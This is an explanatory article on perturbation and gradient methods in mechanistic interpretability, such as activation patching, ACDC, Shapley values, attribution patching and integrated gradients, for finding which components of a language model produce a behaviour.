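# Perturbation and gradient methods for finding which parts of a model cause its behaviour

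## What it means to find the part of a model responsible for a behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every word or word fragment (a "token") that might come next. Training sets the numbers, often billions of them, that determine those scores, and no engineer decides what any one of them is for. When a model gives dangerous instructions or confidently states a falsehood, an auditor may want to know which parts of the network produced the output. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what models do by their internal workings, has two families of methods for identifying these parts. Perturbation methods change a part and measure how the output changes. Gradient methods use calculus to estimate the effect of changing each part, for all the parts at once.

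Either way, the result is a list of parts with a score for each. The list needs careful interpretation because "part", "behaviour" and "responsible" can each mean more than one thing.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text into a vector, which is just a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use to try out methods, the list is 768 numbers long. This vector is the opening value of a running sum, known as the residual stream, and each layer of the network adds two things to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write the update for one layer as

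new sum = old sum + attention(old sum) + feed-forward(old sum + attention(old sum)).

The attention term comes from several parallel attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Each head compares the current token with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds a transformed mixture of their vectors to the sum at the current position. The feed-forward term comes from neurons, which work on each position separately. Each neuron computes a number from the running sum and adds its own fixed vector to that sum, scaled by the number. After the last layer, a matrix converts the sum at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. When predicting the next token, the model gives a higher probability to tokens with higher logits.

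The model's weights are the entries of all these matrices, and they stay the same from prompt to prompt. Its activations are the values that heads, neurons and the running sum have for a particular prompt. Most perturbation methods overwrite activations for a single run, while a lasting repair usually changes weights.

Since heads and neurons all contribute by addition, we can read off almost exactly how much each one adds directly to the final score. This method misses a head in an early layer that matters only because it changes what a later head does. Finding such heads requires either an intervention or a gradient.

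A forward pass computes all the activations in order, from text to logits. A backward pass starts from a single number calculated from the output and works back through the layers, using the chain rule to compute the derivative of that number with respect to every activation. Each derivative measures how fast the number would change if that activation changed slightly and the rest of the network responded. Training uses backward passes to adjust the weights, whereas attribution needs only the derivatives and leaves the weights unchanged.

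Perturbation takes far more computation than gradient methods because it needs a new forward pass for each component it tests. According to Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, which introduced the technique of that name, a gradient estimate for every component needs two forward passes and one backward pass, and a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so testing each head at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. The gradient estimate takes the equivalent of about four, which is roughly 30,000 times less computation. Nanda concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, because a sensible investigator would test large blocks first and split up only those that mattered.

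### Turning a behaviour into a number

Perturbation and gradient methods both need a behaviour metric, a single number that represents the behaviour. They can't work on a description such as "the model refuses harmful requests". The field's standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small identifies which of two people is receiving something.

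A tutorial notebook for a widely used software library, TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, contains a convenient pair of prompts. The first is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", which should end in "Mary". The second has Mary giving the bag, so it should end in "John". Take as the metric

m = logit(Mary) − logit(John).

On the first prompt, GPT-2 small gives m = 3.337, so "Mary" is about 28 times as probable as "John". On the second, m = −3.202. Changing one word moves the metric by about 6.5, and an investigator can ask which components carry that change from the altered word to the output.

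The difference between the two names' logits isolates the model's choice between them better than the probability of "Mary" does. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and the subtraction removes any such constant. It also removes the effect of components that only promote names in general, since they raise both logits equally. Over 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Yet the mean probability of the right name was only 49%. Much of the rest can go to other grammatical continuations, such as "the" or "them", so a metric based on raw probability would mix the choice between names with the choice to use a name at all.

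Which components a method identifies depends as much on the pair of prompts as on the formula. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Comparing that prompt with one about the Louvre highlights components that process the landmark, while comparing it with the same sentence in Italian highlights components that register the language. A component that does the same job on both prompts scores about zero, even if the model needs it to produce the answer. An auditor who compares a harmful request with a harmless one will therefore get a different list of components from an auditor who compares two wordings of the harmful request, and both lists may be right.

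### Three meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the metric is settled and one attention head gets a high score. The head may be necessary, meaning that removing its contribution breaks the behaviour. It may be sufficient, meaning that putting its value from the first prompt into a run on the second makes the model answer as if it had received the first. Or changing the head may be a good way to repair the model. People easily confuse these claims, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

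Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show the difference between necessary and sufficient components. Suppose a behaviour depends on component C, which fires only when A and B both do. Removing either A or B breaks the behaviour, so a removal test detects both. If both are missing, restoring only one does not bring the behaviour back, so a restoration test that restores one component at a time does not detect either. If C instead fires when either A or B does, restoring one is enough to recover the behaviour, but removing only one has no effect, so only the restoration test detects them.

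Their toy model of how a network might complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" shows the same thing in a chain of components. An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Removal picks out the head, the neuron and both input words. Restoration picks out only the neuron, because the neuron's correct value already includes the result of everything upstream. An auditor who ran only the restoration test would miss the earlier steps.

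Wang and colleagues traced the name task in a real model to a circuit (a subset of components that carries out a behaviour) of 26 attention heads. Some of these heads copy the right name to the output, and "backup" heads take over the copying only when the usual ones are removed. If an auditor removes one copying head and the behaviour survives, that head may still have been doing the copying. The circuit also contains heads that work against the right answer, so removing them makes the behaviour stronger. In a harmful model, a head like that would restrain the harmful behaviour, and deleting it because it was "involved" would be a mistake.

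Even a clean result supports a narrower claim than it seems to. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its worked example. If overwriting some activations changes how often a model refuses, that shows the intervention has an effect on the prompts tested, but not that the activations are *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round the model's safeguards).

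Finding the layer where a model seems to store a fact does little to show which layer to edit to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could recall correctly. For each fact, they scrambled the subject's name and measured how far restoring the activations around a given layer recovered the right answer. They then used an editing method, ROME, to overwrite the fact at that layer with a false one. The correlation between recovery and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the localisation result raised this to 94.8%.

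Inserting a falsehood is an unusual kind of repair, and the layers where a model recalls a fact are sometimes also the best ones to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. It compared restoration, ablation and gradient attribution, and all three identified largely the same layers. In one model, LLaDA, those were also the best layers to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In the other, Dream, edits worked over a much wider range of layers and the correlation fell to 0.33. Perturbation and gradient methods can therefore agree on where a model recalls a fact without establishing where to edit it.

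The inference fails in the other direction too. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) started with 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-weight model, which earlier work had identified as responsible for truthfulness. They trained the best possible edit confined to those heads, and it made the model's answers about as truthful as retraining across all the heads did. But edits at 16 random heads often worked just as well, and editing a single head was enough for five of 24 heads chosen at random. The original heads did slightly better when the metric was the probability of fixed multiple-choice answers, but not when it was the text the model wrote. A successful edit shows that changing one place can change the behaviour, which is true of a great many places in a network where each layer feeds all the later ones.

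Location can still be useful for repair. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models on the personal details of invented people, let those details update only certain weights, and then tried to make the models forget them. Three existing methods changed the chosen weights hardly more than any others, and the most precise scored 0.515 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. With a simple method confined to the chosen weights, the models forgot well, and for email addresses they also leaked the least when the researchers later tried to bring the data back by further training. For phone and licence numbers, the best existing method held up equally well. Knowing the true location would therefore help where one exists, but ordinary training may well spread a fact or a habit too widely for there to be one.

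### The choice of unit

These studies counted different things as components, including single heads, windows of several layers, and individual weights. Which parts appear responsible for a behaviour depends on that choice. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time, the model could still do the name task after every removal except that of the first block. When they knocked out all the later blocks together, the model could no longer do the task. Testing the blocks only one at a time would have suggested that the later ones were unnecessary.

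Heads are a popular unit because there are few of them. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons, so every head can be tested in an afternoon, while testing every neuron at every position takes much longer. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the possible units, lists this advantage and the drawback that other heads may compensate for a missing one. Neurons are a finer unit, but many respond to several unrelated concepts. Zhang and colleagues give the usual explanation, that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Even if such a neuron scores highly, an auditor learns little about which of its concepts was involved.

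One response is to learn new units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction (a latent, or learned feature) matches one recognisable concept. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied the method to attention layers, on the grounds that heads also do several unrelated jobs, and the learned features filled a gap in the head-by-head account of the name task. This adds a second trained network, whose units may themselves be open to doubt. Joshi and colleagues point out that a dictionary that reconstructs activations well may not be the only one that does.

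Weights are the finest unit, and coarser units can be badly inadequate, as in Boglioni and colleagues' models with planted data. The researchers drew the permitted weights individually at random from nearly the whole network. Every head would contain some of them, so a ranking of heads could not have isolated them.

### Two meanings of "black-box"

"Black-box" means one thing in discussions of audits and another in discussions of methods, and confusing the two makes the comparison with gradients hard to follow.

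In auditing, "black-box" describes the auditor's access to a system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to choose inputs, query the system and analyse its outputs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, uses essentially the same definition. This access gives no direct way to intervene on a component. The auditor can swap "John" for "Mary" in the prompt, but the swap alters activations throughout the network from that word onwards, and the outputs don't show how much each of the 144 heads contributed to the resulting change of 6.5. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

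The methods literature calls a technique black-box if it runs a function without differentiating it. Here, the auditor replaces a head's output partway through a forward pass, lets the rest of the network run, and reads the metric at the end. "Forward-only perturbation" is a clearer name, since the auditor must be able to change the model's internals, which takes far more access than a chat window or an ordinary programming interface allows. Under Casper and colleagues' scheme, the technique requires either white-box access, meaning full access to the system, or "de facto white-box" access, where auditors can run any procedure on a model but cannot copy its weights.

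Without gradients, an auditor with this permission can still test any single component, because intervening on it directly measures the effect that a gradient only estimates. Searching for the right components is harder. A few hundred heads can be tested one at a time, but neurons, learned features and weights number from tens of thousands into the billions, and there are even more possible groups of them. Forward-only perturbation can replace gradient attribution if it finds the components that are necessary or sufficient for the behaviour, in units fine enough to be informative, with the time and compute the auditor has. Whichever method is used, the auditor needs a separate test to determine whether those components are also the right ones to repair.

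## How perturbation methods score components

### One component at a time

The simplest perturbation method is a sweep through the components, one by one. Take the two prompts about John and Mary, with the behaviour metric m = logit(Mary) − logit(John). To score the attention heads of GPT-2 small, an auditor would:

1. run the model on the first prompt and record m, which is 3.337;
2. run it on the second prompt and save every head's output;
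3. run the first prompt again, overwrite one head's output with the saved one, and let the later layers respond;
4. record the new m and subtract the original;
5. restore that head and return to step 3 with the next one.

If m came out at 2.337 with some head overwritten, that head's exact effect would be −1. In the notation of Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, slightly simplified, the exact effect of a component n is

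effect(n) = m(first prompt, with n set to its value on the second prompt) − m(first prompt).

Perturbing a head leaves the values in earlier layers unchanged, while later layers recompute theirs. The measured effect therefore includes both the head's direct contribution to the final score and its influence on later heads.

One pair of prompts may be unrepresentative, so researchers usually average the results over many pairs. Kramár and colleagues rank components by the absolute value of this average. A head that raises m by 1 on half the pairs and lowers it by 1 on the other half would average zero, so the individual results are worth keeping too.

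A sweep over N components takes N + 2 forward passes for each pair of prompts, including two initial passes. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so sweeping them takes 146 passes. For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion components on a 1,024-token prompt, treating each neuron at each position as a separate component.

### What to put in a component's place

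The sweep above took its replacement value from a contrasting prompt, but an auditor could also use zero or an average. These replacements test different things, as we can see by writing a head's output as its average over many prompts plus a deviation specific to the current prompt.

Replacing the head's output with zero removes both parts, so it measures the effect of the head contributing nothing. But the later layers were trained with the average part present, so removing it may disturb them even if the head did nothing specific to this prompt. For this reason, *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020), a study of image-recognition networks, replaces outputs with their mean.

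Mean replacement removes only the difference between the head's output on this prompt and its average output, so it tests whether the behaviour depends on what the head computed from this prompt in particular. The result depends on which prompts go into the average. An average over sentences about John and Mary still contains the information that the sentence involves two people and a gift, while an average over ordinary web text contains much less of this information.

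Replacing a head's output with its output on a contrasting prompt keeps the average part and swaps one deviation for another, so it tests only whether the head carries the difference between the two prompts. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer this replacement, citing an argument that zeros and means push activations too far from values the model could produce. They also found that the choice of replacement can change which components a method identifies. Zero and mean replacement have the advantage that the auditor doesn't have to write a matched prompt.

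### The two directions of patching

With a matched pair, the auditor can run both the removal test and the restoration test described earlier. The removal test, called noising, copies values from the contrasting prompt into the original run. On the name task, m starts at 3.337, and the auditor looks for necessary components, whose replacement lowers m.

Denoising, the restoration test, copies values from the original prompt into the contrasting run. It starts from m = −3.202 and looks for sufficient components, which bring m up. A convenient score is the fraction of the gap that the patch recovers:

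recovery = (patched m + 3.202) / 6.539.

A recovery near 1 shows only that the head is sufficient when patched into the contrasting run, which already contains two names and a sentence about giving. The head has to add only the information about which name is right, so high recovery does not mean it could do the task alone.

Causal tracing, which Hase and colleagues used to locate facts in GPT-J, is a form of denoising that creates the contrasting run by adding random noise to the vectors for the subject's name. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the fact is that the Space Needle is in Seattle, so the noise is added to the vectors for "Space Needle". The method's developers restored activations at one layer and one position at a time, and tested the attention and feed-forward outputs separately. They concluded that early feed-forward blocks retrieve the fact at the subject's position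 and that attention later moves it to the end of the prompt.

Each direction needs its own sweep. Testing for both need and sufficiency therefore takes about 2N passes per pair.

### Doing the same to weights

An auditor can also overwrite weights. Zeroing the weights through which a head writes to the running sum makes the head's output zero, and Conmy and colleagues note that zeroing weights and zeroing activations are generally equivalent. However, a weight change applies at every position and on every prompt, while an activation patch can be limited to a single word.

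Weights are the same for every prompt, so the auditor can't replace them with their values on a contrasting prompt. The auditor has to use zero, random noise, or the weights of an earlier version of the model if one is available. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, mostly use zero. Their components include single rows of weight matrices, and they divide GPT-2 into 64,512 components of about this size. The sweep is otherwise unchanged. The auditor sets one component's weights to zero, runs the prompt, records m, and restores the weights. Weight ablation is convenient because, after a successful test, the auditor can leave the weights at zero as a possible repair.

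### Changing many components at once

As the logic gates showed, removing components one at a time can mislead when they interact. If either of two heads, A and B, is enough for a score of 1, removing just one leaves the score unchanged, so the sweep gives both heads an effect of zero. If the model needs both heads, removing either one lowers the score from 1 to 0, so their effects add up to 2 even though the original score was only 1.

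Testing components in groups can save passes. Kramár and colleagues describe a hierarchical search that patches large blocks of components, then searches within those with the largest effects. If one neuron among the 36,864 in GPT-2 small were responsible for a behaviour, repeated halving would find it in at most 32 passes. The search saves fewer passes when more neurons are important. It also relies on a block's effect being roughly the sum of its members' effects, so it can miss a block in which a strong positive and a strong negative component cancel out.

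With random groups, the scores don't depend on one fixed division into blocks. In the version that Kramár and colleagues call subsampling, each component has the same small chance of being in the patched group. A component's score is the average effect of the groups that contain it minus the average effect of the groups that don't, so every forward pass provides some evidence about all N components.

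COAR (component attribution via regression), the method of Shah and colleagues, fits a linear model to the results of random ablations. For a given input, it works as follows:

1. Choose a fraction α of the components to ablate, such as 2.5%.
2. Draw a random subset of that size, ablate all of it, run the model and record the metric y.
3. Write down a list s of N digits, with 0 for each ablated component and 1 for each intact one.
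4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for R random subsets.
5. Find the scores w₁, …, w_N and the constant b that minimise

Σᵢ (b + sᵢ · w − yᵢ)²,

where i runs over the R subsets and sᵢ · w is the sum of the scores of the components left intact in run i.

This is ordinary linear regression. A positive score means that ablating the component lowers the metric, which is the opposite sign from the exact effect defined above. The fitted model also predicts the metric after ablating any set of components, as the sum of the remaining components' scores plus b.

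Because every subset has the same size, adding a constant to all the scores and adjusting b to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged. The regression therefore determines the ranking of the components and the gaps between their scores, but not the scores' overall level. Drawing subsets of different sizes would determine the level too.

A COAR score measures, roughly, the average effect of ablating a component when a random fraction α of the others is also missing. If either head A or head B is enough to produce the behaviour, ablating A matters only in the runs where B is also missing. With α at 2.5%, A's score is about 0.025, which is better than the zero it gets in the sweep but still easy to miss in the noise. Raising α would make the pair easier to detect, but it would also mean measuring a more heavily damaged model.

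COAR needs R forward passes for each input. With N unknown scores, plain least squares needs R to be at least about N to give a unique answer, and larger than that to average out the interactions between components. For GPT-2's 64,512 components, Shah and colleagues used 200,000 passes per text, about three times as many as a one-at-a-time sweep. The extra passes let COAR predict the effect of ablating several components together, which a sweep doesn't test.

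### Shapley values

COAR averages over ablations of one size, whereas the Shapley value averages over all sizes. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it was designed to divide a group's winnings fairly among players who contribute more in some teams than in others. Ghorbani and Zou apply it to networks by treating the components as players and the network's performance as the winnings.

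Let V(S) be the metric when only the components in the set S are intact and all the others are ablated. The Shapley value of component i is

φ(i) = (1/N) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(N−1, |S|).

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and C(N−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. The formula computes the average improvement from adding i to a set of each possible size, then averages those results over the sizes.

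Ghorbani and Zou justify the formula by the conditions it satisfies. A component that never changes the metric gets a value of zero. Two components that are interchangeable in every set get equal values. If the metric is the sum of two other metrics, each component's value is the sum of its values under those two. The values also add up to the whole difference between the intact model and the model with everything ablated, and no other formula meets all these conditions.

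Heads A and B each have a Shapley value of ½ if either one is enough to produce the behaviour, and also if the model needs both. Unlike the sweep's results, these values add up correctly in both cases, but an auditor cannot tell from them whether removing one head would stop the behaviour.

Computing the formula exactly takes 2^N evaluations, one for every possible set, or about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the Shapley value by sampling. They put the components in a random order, ablate them one after another, and credit each with the drop in performance its ablation causes. The average of these drops over many random orders converges to the Shapley value. One order takes about N evaluations and gives one sample for every component, so K orders take about KN evaluations. Each evaluation measures accuracy on a batch of images, so the number of inputs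 processed is much larger.

Two shortcuts reduce the number of evaluations. The first is to stop evaluating an order once performance has fallen below a threshold and give the remaining components zero credit. This cuts the work by nearly a factor of ten, but a component then gets credit only in orders where it is removed early, while the network still works. The second is to keep a confidence interval for each component and continue sampling only those whose interval includes the cut-off for the top 100. In a network with 2,976 filters (the image-model counterpart of neurons), this reduced the samples needed from around 100,000 per filter to under 10,000 for most filters. The rank correlation with the slower estimates was 0.988.

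In Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, ablating the 10 filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and ablating the top 20 cut it to 8%. Ablating 20 random filters made no difference. So the method found filters the network needed, but the test doesn't show whether a ranking that needs less compute would have found them too.

The metric here was accuracy, which counts right answers. It changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Forward-only perturbation can use accuracy directly because it needs only the metric's value, whereas a gradient method would need a smooth substitute. The same would hold for the share of a model's answers that human raters judged harmful.

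### Removing connections greedily

The methods so far give each component a score. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) instead tries to find a circuit by deleting every connection the behaviour doesn't need. A connection, or edge, is one component's contribution to the input of a later one. That input is a sum of earlier outputs, so the investigator can replace one term for one recipient without replacing it for the others.

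To decide whether a deletion matters, ACDC usually compares the model's full set of next-token probabilities before and after. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p(t) log[p(t)/q(t)],

where p(t) is the intact model's probability for token t, q(t) is the reduced model's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Unlike a difference of two logits, it also registers deletions that make the right answer more probable. In principle this protects heads that work against the right answer, although in practice ACDC kept them only at very strict settings.

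The algorithm begins with every edge in place and a threshold τ:

1. Start at the output and work back towards the input, one component at a time.
2. For each edge into the current component, replace its value with the one from the contrasting prompt. Edges deleted earlier keep their replacement values.
3. If the KL divergence rises by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. When every edge has had its turn, return the ones that remain.

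Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It has also found a new route, on sentences like "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which the model completes with "he". The surviving edges ran from the name through the word "is" to the end of the sentence. The researchers then checked the attention patterns in ordinary runs, which matched this route.

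The size of the circuit depends heavily on the threshold τ. In a small model that completes Python documentation, a threshold of 0.005 kept 258 of 1,377 edges, and the right answer's average lead over the wrong ones was 0.58, close to the full model's 0.48. A threshold of 0.095 kept 34 edges, and the lead fell to −1.7. This smaller circuit resembled one researchers proposed by hand, which did about as badly, with a lead of −1.6. Hundreds of deletions can together break the behaviour even when each one has an effect below τ.

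The search is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders a deletion, so the order of testing can change the result. If either head A or head B is enough for the behaviour, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first, because the behaviour survives without it, and keeps the other, which has then become essential. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer with this structure and got this result. The remaining circuit is enough for the behaviour, but an auditor who disabled only the head in it would see no change in the full model's behaviour.

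ACDC needs one forward pass per edge on each pair of prompts, plus a few to start with. The number of passes grows quadratically with the number of components, because N components have at most N(N−1)/2 pairs. This holds even if each head's three inputs (its queries, keys and values) count separately, as they do in the figure of 32,000. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write that the growth is exponential, which overstates it. Quadratic growth still rules out running ACDC on units as small as neurons, since those of GPT-2 small alone have more than 600 million possible connections between layers.

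## How gradient methods score components

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching uses calculus to estimate the effect of each patch, instead of running the patched model. Take the prompts about John and Mary again, and let a be one head's output on the first prompt and a′ its output on the second. When an auditor overwrites a with a′, the metric becomes

m(a′) = m(a) + (a′ − a) · g + higher-order terms,

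where g is the gradient of m with respect to the head's output, on the unmodified first prompt. Both a and g are lists of numbers, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The higher-order terms involve squares and higher powers of the change, so they fade quickly as the change gets smaller. Leaving them out gives the estimate

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · g.

Suppose a head outputs just two numbers, (2, 1) on the first prompt and (0, 2) on the second, and the gradient is (0.6, 0.2). Patching would change the output by (−2, 1), so the estimated effect is −1.2 + 0.2 = −1. A real patch would give the same answer if the metric changed linearly from a to a′. The more the metric curves between them, the worse the estimate can be.

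Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every component, because all the estimates start from the same unmodified first prompt. The forward passes, one on each prompt, give a and a′ for every component, and the backward pass gives every g. The total compute therefore stays at about four forward passes, however many components the auditor scores.

This estimate is for the removal test. For the restoration test, which Nanda used when introducing the method, the auditor takes the gradient on the second prompt and multiplies it by a − a′. Doing both tests requires a second backward pass but no extra forward passes.

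Nanda also points out that the estimates add up within a layer. An attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores at each position, so an auditor can break a layer's score down by head and position without running the model again. Scores from different layers don't add up this way, because part of an early head's effect passes through later heads and would be counted twice.

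The same three passes can also score connections. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) estimates the effect of the connection from component u to a later component v as the change in u's output times the gradient with respect to v's input. This works because v's input is a sum that includes u's output, so changing u's output changes the sum by the same amount.

For weights, the estimate has the same form. If θ is a weight's current value and θ′ its replacement, then

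effect ≈ (θ′ − θ) × ∂m/∂θ.

Setting θ′ = 0 gives −θ × ∂m/∂θ, which estimates the effect of zeroing the weight. To find out which changes during training produced a behaviour, an auditor can take θ′ from an earlier version of the model. Each prompt needs only one forward and one backward pass, because the auditor already has the replacement weights and needs no contrasting prompt. Adding the estimates for all the weights in a row or matrix gives a score for that row or matrix.

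### What could change the output and what did

Some methods rank components by the gradient alone, without multiplying it by the change. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, explain the difference using a linear model, whose output is a sum of coefficients times feature values. A coefficient measures how strongly the output would respond to a feature, and the product measures how much the feature contributed. In a neural network, the gradient corresponds to the coefficient.

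A neuron might output 0 on both prompts and have a gradient of 5. Raising its output by one unit would raise the metric by about 5, but the neuron did nothing to make the model answer differently on the two prompts. A second neuron has a gradient of only 0.1, but its output differs by 20 between the prompts, so it accounts for a difference of about 2 in the metric. Multiplying each neuron's gradient by the difference in its output therefore ranks the second neuron higher, even though its gradient is smaller.

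An auditor who wants to know what caused a harmful answer needs the product. The gradient alone is more useful for finding places where someone could induce or suppress the behaviour, but even then its size depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If a neuron's outputs were ten times larger and its outgoing weights ten times smaller, the model would behave identically, but the neuron's gradient would be ten times smaller, while the product would stay the same.

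### Integrated gradients

A gradient describes the metric's response only near the starting point, where the metric may be unusually flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function F(x) that equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 above that. If the actual value of x is 2 and the replacement value is 0, replacing x lowers F from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero.

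Integrated gradients, their remedy, averages the gradient along a straight line between the replacement value and the actual value. With the sign convention used above, the score for input i is

score(i) = (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt,

where x is the list of actual values, x′ the list of replacements, and t runs from 0 (fully replaced) to 1 (intact). In the example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average is ½, and the score is −2 × ½ = −1, which is exactly right. With several inputs, the scores always add up to the whole change F(x′) − F(x), a property called completeness.

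In practice, the investigator replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points, or steps. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, which together take about as much computation as three forward passes. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the scores within 5% of the true total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend comparing the sum with the actual change in F and adding steps if the two disagree. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) used 128 steps for AlexNet, an early image classifier. Hanna and colleagues, who aimed to select connections rather than account for the total precisely, used only five for GPT-2 small.

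With five steps, integrated gradients takes about as much computation as 17 forward passes per pair of prompts, including the two initial runs. With 48 steps, it takes as much as 146, the same as patching all 144 heads, which gives exact effects. Integrated gradients therefore saves computation on small sets of components only if a few steps are enough. For neurons or connections, it takes far less computation than patching each one, even with 48 steps.

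The original method scores inputs, but it can be extended to internal components in more than one way. Hanna and colleagues blend the two prompts' token vectors, run the model on each blend, and record the gradient at every component. A component's score is its average gradient times the difference between its outputs on the two original prompts. Another version blends the components' own outputs one layer at a time, so it needs more computation for deeper models.

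*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out a flaw in the first version. A component's output may not change at a steady rate as the prompts blend, so the chain rule requires multiplying each step's gradient by the change in output during that step. The corrected version, called conductance, gave very similar scores in the paper's tests.

Averaging also makes more metrics usable, such as the KL divergence that ACDC uses. KL divergence is at its minimum on the intact model, so its gradient there is zero, and attribution patching would score every component zero. Hanna and colleagues note that the blended inputs avoid this problem.

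Averaging also changes the scores of the two heads A and B from earlier. Give each head the value 1 when intact and 0 when ablated. The metric is then AB if the model needs both heads, and A + B − AB if either is enough. The gradient at the intact model gives each head an effect of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, as the one-at-a-time sweep did. Integrated gradients gives each head ½ in both cases, which is also its Shapley value. The two methods can differ, however. If the metric is the smaller of two inputs, with intact values of 1 and 3 and replacement values of 0, integrated gradients assigns the whole change to the first input, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

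### Altering the backward pass

Other methods use a single backward pass but change how it computes derivatives. Most of them come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts at the output and divides credit for it among the inputs of each layer in proportion to their contributions. If one input contributes 3 to a neuron and another contributes 1, they receive three quarters and one quarter of the neuron's credit. The total credit stays the same from layer to layer.

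Relevance patching (*RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient g in attribution patching with a coefficient from these rules. The forward pass doesn't change, but the backward pass treats certain quantities that depend on the input as constants. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this as taking the gradient through a replacement model with the same outputs but different derivatives. Relevance patching takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching.

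One of these quantities is the divisor in normalisation. Before each attention or feed-forward block, a transformer divides the running sum by a measure of its overall size. If an auditor removes one head's contribution and the sum shrinks, the division enlarges everything that remains and hides some of the damage. The ordinary gradient includes this compensation, unless the divisor is treated as a constant. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to treat it as a constant. Doubling the whole running sum barely changes the normalised result, so multiplying the ordinary gradient by the values gives a total close to zero, and more than 99% of the credit disappears at this step.

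Gradient methods can double-count a component that affects both factors of a product. In an attention head, the weight on an earlier token depends on the product of a query from the current position and a key from the earlier one, and the same component can affect both. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with an input of 3, a query of 4 × 3 = 12 and a key of 5 × 3 = 15. The product is 180, so setting the input to zero removes 180. The gradient is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, and multiplying it by 3 gives 360, twice the right answer. The paper's method, GIM (gradient interaction modifications), halves the gradient at such products. Integrated gradients would also give 180 here, but with more passes. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is a crude correction. If a component affects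 only the query, the ordinary estimate is already correct and halving makes it too small.

The softmax is the step that turns the products of queries and keys, called attention scores, into attention weights that add up to 1. Raising one position's score takes weight away from the others. If sⱼ is the weight on position j, and gⱼ is the derivative of the metric with respect to that weight, Edin and colleagues show that

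∂m/∂(score j) = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ).

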